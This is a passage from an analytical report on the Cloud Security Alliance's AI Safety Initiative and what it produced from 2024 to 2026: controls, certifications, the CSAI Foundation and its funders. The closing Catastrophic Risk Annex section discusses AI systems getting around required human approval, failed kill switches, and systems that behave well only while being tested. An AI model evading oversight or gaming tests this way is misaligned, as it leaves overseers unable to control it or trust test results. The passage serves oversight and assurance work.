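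Altman's argument works well for faults that can be fixed after they appear, because no laboratory would have found them all in advance. If a chatbot leaks a customer's address, the company can fix the fault and CSA can add a safeguard to its list, which helps the next company. The argument works badly for a failure too serious to recover from. Reavis predicted that within a year several new models would show abilities "that we can't predict", and that people would feel "whiplash". If he was right, guidance based on last year's problems might arrive too late. Altman's company was also selling the product whose adoption the argument defends, which doesn't make the argument wrong but is a reason to look for support from someone else.

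### Regulation and the large developers

Reavis told Duo's news site, Decipher, that AI would be "more heavily regulated than we've seen in cloud computing". He was encouraged that companies were more welcoming of regulation this time, partly because the stakes were higher. He told Vizard much the same about the makers of the largest models and the big cloud providers. He said they thought AI could change the world, perhaps in an "existential" way, and did not want "all the responsibility for all the decisions", so they wanted governments on board.

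This evidence is second-hand, and it comes from the head of an organisation that had just gained these companies as partners. It may well be accurate, but it is much easier to welcome a conversation about regulation than a particular law with fines. A company that wishes to share responsibility may sincerely think that such decisions belong to the public, or it may want someone else to share the blame.

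Vizard asked about the many companies that were experimenting with AI but hesitated to put it into everyday use because they did not know what a regulator might later punish. Reavis gave them little guidance on what they could safely do. He expected a mixture of new laws and new interpretations of existing ones, and thought that AI companies would need to respect traditional copyright. He had not studied the details of the European Union's AI Act, but said "people tell me it's pretty reasonable".

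He was more helpful on the risk that separate efforts would produce conflicting rules. He said governments would duplicate some work because each has to protect its own citizens, but that the various groups were "80, 90%" in agreement about the subject. CSA could write down the common part and let everyone use it for free, which would save a lot of repeated work. Like Sima's 95%, though, the figure is a guess, and companies probably most need advice on the part still in dispute.

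### Whether ordinary companies had a place

Vizard also questioned who the initiative was for. Its founders were mostly AI providers, and he said an average company might see it as "the tech bros hanging out". He asked whether such companies needed to be part of the process.

Duo reported that CSA had wanted to work on AI for several years, and that the combination of generative AI with the cloud prompted it to act. Reavis said that CSA "floated some ideas to industry partners" and heard back from them. So CSA started the effort and consulted industry early. Reavis did not mention asking hospitals or retailers what they needed.

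Reavis answered Vizard by describing a meeting a few months earlier with Singapore's cybersecurity agency. The agency told him that a small country would not have its own OpenAI or Google. Its businesses would be users of AI, so they needed to know how to use it securely more than how the models work inside. Reavis thought the same was true of most companies, which had to know whether they handled data properly, which rules applied to them and whether their use of AI was ethical. He compared this to the old question of whether a company was ready for the cloud. He added that anyone could sign up on the initiative's website, including small businesses and auditors.

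This shows that CSA had thought about what ordinary companies need to learn, but it leaves open how much say they would have. An open working group gives them an opportunity to take part, but small businesses, unlike large AI companies, usually can't pay someone to attend every fortnight. Reavis also expected that companies using AI would need some certification of their own, whereas in the cloud the main question had been whether the providers complied. Ordinary companies would then have to meet the initiative's standards, which is a good reason for them to want to help write them.

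## What the initiative produced from 2024 to 2026

CSA's launch announcement set no deadlines, but its chief executive, Jim Reavis, gave two target dates in interviews. In December 2023 he told Duo that he hoped to have a completed framework of AI controls within a year. Early in 2024 he forecast a "fully baked" certification programme for organisations, also within a year. CSA released the controls on 10 July 2025, about seven months late, and opened the full certification on 20 November 2025, more than ten months late.

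### The cloud sequence again

CSA repeated nearly every step it had taken for cloud computing:

| Step | Cloud | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance papers | April 2009 | May 2024, after the ChatGPT paper of 2023 |
| Catalogue of controls | April 2010 | July 2025 |
| Credential for individuals | September 2010 | by March 2026 |
| Questionnaire for suppliers | October 2010 | July 2025 |
| Public registry | announced August 2011 | October 2025 |
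| Certification above self-assessment | September 2013 | November 2025 |

CSA took more than three years to get from a catalogue of controls to a certification for cloud, and four months to do the same for AI. It already had a registry and a scheme to copy, and the first version of the AI certification also required less of outside auditors.

CSA released three papers at the RSA Conference in May 2024, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Cloud Security Alliance releases three papers offering guidance for AI implementation*. One sets out an organisation's core security duties, such as protecting data and managing weaknesses in models. Another uses past AI failures to propose a benchmark for resilience, and the third surveys the law. Caleb Sima, the initiative's chair, promised many more. By March 2026, CSA counted over 30 white papers.

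The initiative's main product is the AI Controls Matrix (AICM). Its first version had 243 controls in 18 domains, according to the Cloud Security Alliance (2025). The matrix divides responsibility among the companies that run the computers, train the models, connect models to other services and build the finished application. A dental practice's booking chatbot may depend on all of these companies, and if patient records leak, the matrix should make it easier to tell whose safeguard failed. CSA also provided a questionnaire, the AI-CAIQ, which turns the controls into questions for a supplier.

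Version 1.1 has 247 controls and 320 questions, according to Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security AI Controls Matrix Turns AI Governance Into Assessment Framework*. CSA dates the accompanying *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* to 22 June 2026. Thirteen of the controls are in the Model Security domain, which covers matters such as protecting a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. CSA had thus written safeguards for the small part of the job that Sima thought was specific to AI. Virtualization Review treated the audit instructions and other supporting material as more important than the four added controls. That seems right, because a company can't do much with a control objective until it knows what evidence an auditor will want.

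On 23 October 2025 CSA opened its registry to AI self-assessments under the name STAR for AI (Cloud Security Alliance, 2025). At Level 1 a company publishes its own answers to the AI questionnaire. According to CSA's *Understanding STAR for AI Level 2*, Level 2 originally required a completed questionnaire, a passing score from a CSA tool called Valid-AI-ted, and a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for how an organisation manages AI.

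The scoring tool is an AI system that checks a company's answers for "completeness, clarity, and governance maturity", according to the Cloud Security Alliance (2025). An independent auditor examined the company for the ISO certificate, but that audit covers how the company manages AI, and none of the three requirements made an outsider test CSA's controls one by one. For example, the tool could mark down a vague answer about departing employees' accounts, but it could not detect accounts that had stayed open for a month.

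CSA has since dealt with at least part of this problem. By November 2026 it offered four routes to Level 2, listed in *Security, Trust, Assurance & Risk (STAR) Program*. All still require a pass from Valid-AI-ted, but *Demonstrate Trusted AI Security with STAR for AI* describes one route as showing that the extra AI and cloud controls are "implemented and assessed", which is much closer to the 2013 cloud certification. Another lets a company extend an ordinary security certificate to AI without ISO/IEC 42001.

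Reavis had also expected companies that only use AI to need their own certification. That part of his forecast has not come true, because STAR for AI is for organisations that put AI into the services they offer. The dental practice can look up its supplier in the registry and read CSA's guidelines for AI customers, but there is no certificate for the practice itself.

The credential for individuals is the Trusted AI Safety Expert (TAISE), which CSA developed with Northeastern University. In March 2026 CSA announced three more tracks, for executives, for security staff who work with AI agents, and for high school students. It also plans to certify the agents themselves. An agent's certification could become outdated faster than a person's, because a company can replace the model inside an agent overnight.

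### Who uses it

Security Boulevard's *Frameworks Don’t Build Trust. Adoption Does* (2026) notes that CSA's matrix won a 2026 CSO Award. CSA also announced silver Globee Awards for TAISE and Valid-AI-ted. These awards reflect judges' opinions of the products, so the registry is better evidence of use.

The usual figure for the registry, more than 3,400 assessments, is little help here, because CSA's own page describes them as assessments of cloud providers. The AI part began with very few companies. Microsoft and Zendesk, which sells customer-service software, were the first two at Level 2. About ten weeks later Andesite (2025), which sells an AI product for security teams, announced that it was the third in the world. (The announcement has the date January 2025, before the scheme existed, so the year is evidently a misprint for 2026.)

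Some small companies have used Level 1. CSA's *STAR Registry Listing for Critical AI SaaS on Google Cloud* (2026) lists a self-assessment that an Australian software service posted in February 2026. Breakout Learning reported that it was among the first in its sector to post one. These are only examples, but they show that companies without a large compliance department can take part. The original STAR registry had only three entries after six months, so a slow start doesn't mean the new one will fail.

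Security Boulevard described the absence of specialist companies that sell security products for AI agents as a "legitimacy problem", because buyers could not judge those companies by the standards they claimed to enforce. The early entrants were large cloud and software companies that already had staff for this kind of paperwork. The complaint is fair, and Andesite is at most a partial exception, because it sells AI that helps security teams with investigations, not safeguards for other companies' agents.

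In June 2026 CSA began to let companies display AIUC-1, a certificate that depends on testing how an AI agent behaves. It requires quarterly "red-teaming", in which testers try to make the agent misbehave, according to the Cloud Security Alliance (2026). A questionnaire can't replace this testing. The company behind AIUC-1 also insures AI agents, which gives it a reason to find faults before it has to pay for them, but it also earns money from the companies it certifies. CSA contributes to the standard.

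### The launch partners and CISA

All five launch partners had people on the initiative's Executive Leadership Council, according to a copy of the Cloud Security Alliance's web page from early June 2026. So did CISA:

- **Amazon:** Anish Karmarkar, who leads a standards programme at its cloud business
- **Anthropic:** Jason Clinton, its chief security officer
- **Google:** Vijay Bolina of Google DeepMind and Phil Venables of Google Cloud
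- **Microsoft:** Yonatan Zunger, a corporate vice president for AI safety and security
- **OpenAI:** Nick Hamilton
- **CISA:** Christine Lai

The companies held half of the 12 seats. Sima held another, and the rest went to people outside the launch partners, including Tony Sager of the Center for Internet Security, a non-profit. Amazon had supplied no statement for the launch, so Karmarkar's inclusion is useful evidence that the company did more than allow its name to be used.

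But the list was already out of date. In March, CSA had called Venables the former security chief of Google Cloud. The same web page describes the AI certification as "forthcoming", although CSA had opened it the previous November. The list therefore shows that the partners and CISA took part at some stage, but not that they were still active in 2026. CSA gave the council the job of setting a "north star" for AI best practices, but the page does not record what its members decided.

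The partners have been slower to use the certification scheme. Microsoft has used it the most. CSA's *STAR Registry Listing for Microsoft 365* shows both AI levels for Microsoft's office software, which includes its Copilot assistant. *Microsoft leads the way earning CSA STAR for AI 42001* (Om_Vaiti, 2025), a post for the company, presents the award as part of a wider programme of publishing how Microsoft governs AI. But CSA's *Listings for Microsoft* shows only cloud entries for Azure, Microsoft's cloud service.

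Anthropic posted an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate two days before STAR for AI opened, and CSA praised the company as an "early leader". More than a year later, CSA's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025) still showed only that certificate. Anthropic has neither level of STAR for AI because both require the AI questionnaire, which its listing lacks.

OpenAI has listed its business products with CSA since April 2024, but CSA's *Listings for OpenAI* had only the cloud questionnaire in mid-November 2026. CSA's *Listings for Amazon* (October copy) and *Listings for Google* (August copy) also had cloud entries but nothing under STAR for AI. Google Cloud was the first company to pass Valid-AI-ted, in August 2025, according to the Cloud Security Alliance (2025), but it passed with its cloud self-assessment.

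The companies may still use the AI Controls Matrix internally, since anyone can download it, and they may publish similar information elsewhere. But a customer who looks up ChatGPT in the registry finds answers to questions that CSA wrote for cloud services. OpenAI's head of security had predicted that the guidelines would set standards, and OpenAI could have shown publicly how it met them by filling in a form.

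On 18 July 2024, the five companies also helped found another group working on the same problem, the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and others launch AI cybersecurity consortium* (2024). Campus Technology's *Tech Giants Form Open Source AI Security Group* (2024) lists Google and Microsoft as "premier" sponsors and Amazon, Anthropic and OpenAI as ordinary founding members. CoSAI planned a list of common AI weaknesses, a scorecard for monitoring systems, advice on where to spend money on security, and work on the risks of software and models from outside suppliers.

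CoSAI's work overlaps heavily with CSA's programme, though CoSAI focuses more on tools for developers and CSA more on audits. For CSA, CoSAI was a sign that its December 2023 partnership was not exclusive. The two groups later chose to cooperate, and in March 2026 CSA announced that it had a seat on CoSAI's technical steering committee.

### The CSAI Foundation

On 23 March 2026 CSA launched a separate organisation, the CSAI Foundation, which it called the "next evolution" of the AI Safety Initiative (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026). Unlike CSA, which is a business league, the foundation is a charity under section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code, so it has to serve the public and donors can usually deduct their gifts. This makes it better suited to receive money from philanthropies. In November 2026 CSA still used the old name on a page for the *AI Safety Initiative Corporate Member Leadership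 Council*.

The foundation focuses mainly on AI agents, systems that act as well as write, which Sima had predicted. Its slogan is "Securing the Agentic Control Plane". The control plane identifies which agent is acting, determines what it may do and checks whether it is behaving as it should. CSA said it would go beyond writing best practices and start "operating the trust infrastructure" for agents.

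In March CSA planned to assign official catalogue numbers to security flaws in AI agents, so that everyone could refer to a flaw by the same number. In April it received the authority to issue these numbers, but at first only for flaws in its own software tools, according to Virtualization Review's *CSAI Foundation Expands Agentic AI Security Push*.

CSA also took over two existing specifications for controlling agents. One, Autonomous Action Runtime Management, came from the compliance company Vanta. It requires software to intercept an agent's action before it happens, compare it with the organisation's rules and the purpose of the task, and keep a record that nobody can secretly alter. If the dental practice's chatbot tried to cancel a week of appointments, such a system could hold the request until a receptionist approved it. This addresses the problem of agents much more directly than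 another questionnaire would.

Two people from the 2023 launch spoke again in March 2026, both in new jobs. Jen Easterly, the former director of CISA and now chief executive of RSAC, which runs the RSA Conference, welcomed the foundation's unveiling at the conference. Venables, now at the venture capital firm Ballistic Ventures, praised CSA's "agile delivery of research solutions". CSA did not quote any current CISA officials or current employees of the launch partners.

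In August 2026, the Cloud Security Alliance's *CSAI Foundation* page listed Rubrik, Qualys, Zscaler and Coefficient Giving as "underwriting the mission". None of them was a launch partner, though Qualys and Zscaler had supported CSA at its founding in 2009. Coefficient Giving is a philanthropic organisation that funds AI safety work. CSA did not publish the size of any contribution.

The three companies sell security products, and some of the foundation's work is closely related to their business. Rubrik, which sells software for protecting and recovering data, is the lead founding partner of an AI Resilience Center of Excellence, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Cloud Security Alliance Launches AI Resilience Center Of Excellence* (2026). The centre's work includes recovering data after an AI agent causes damage. Qualys, which sells software for finding and fixing security weaknesses, worked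 with CSA on a paper about organising that task. These companies know their subjects well, but their advice is likely to favour problems their products can solve.

The Qualys paper, *The VulnOps Operating Model*, came out on 27 October 2026, and a paper on redesigning security departments around AI followed on 3 November. By late November the Cloud Security Alliance's *CSAI Foundation* page also included a standard for judging AI systems that test a company's defences by attacking them. The series grew out of a report on preparing for Mythos, one of Anthropic's models. Reavis had warned in early 2024 about AI that finds weaknesses in code. CSA was now writing guidance for companies that had to keep up with models built by its launch partners.

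### The Catastrophic Risk Annex

The Catastrophic Risk Annex is CSA's first project aimed directly at the "much more powerful AI systems" mentioned in its 2023 announcement. CSA announced the annex in outline in March 2026 and reported at the end of April that Coefficient Giving was supporting it. The annex concerns loss of human oversight, uncontrolled behaviour by AI systems and other harms that could be irreversible and affect a whole society.

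In *The Catastrophic Risk Annex* (2026), CSA says it will first identify the existing controls that matter most for catastrophic risks, then write new ones where there are gaps, and finally define the evidence assessors should ask for. Assessors would check, for example, that an AI system cannot get around a required human approval and that a "kill switch" works under pressure. To test the switch, an assessor could give an agent a long task, order it to stop halfway, and then look for anything still running.

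This is an advance on what CSA offered in 2023. Tests like these can reveal a switch that doesn't work, but they are less informative about a system capable enough to recognise a test and behave well until it ends. Passing would also show only that people can contain the system tested, and a more capable successor might need different controls.

CSA planned to turn the risks into controls by September 2026, work out how to test them by December, run pilot assessments with AI laboratories and other organisations in the first half of 2027, and publish registry entries and a report by the end of that year. The plan has changed a little since. In August the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) described three phases instead of four and did not mention the registry entries. According to the project page, *Catastrophic Risk Annex*, the writing can continue into 2027, but completion is still due in December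 of that year.

CSA says the controls will come from a group of experts in AI safety, cybersecurity and national security. It has named its chief technology officer and chief scientific officer as the project's leaders, but the project page does not list the experts. On the same page, CSA invites organisations to express interest in a pilot audit but does not name any that have agreed to one. The project depends on at least one AI laboratory agreeing to give assessors far more access than a questionnaire requires.
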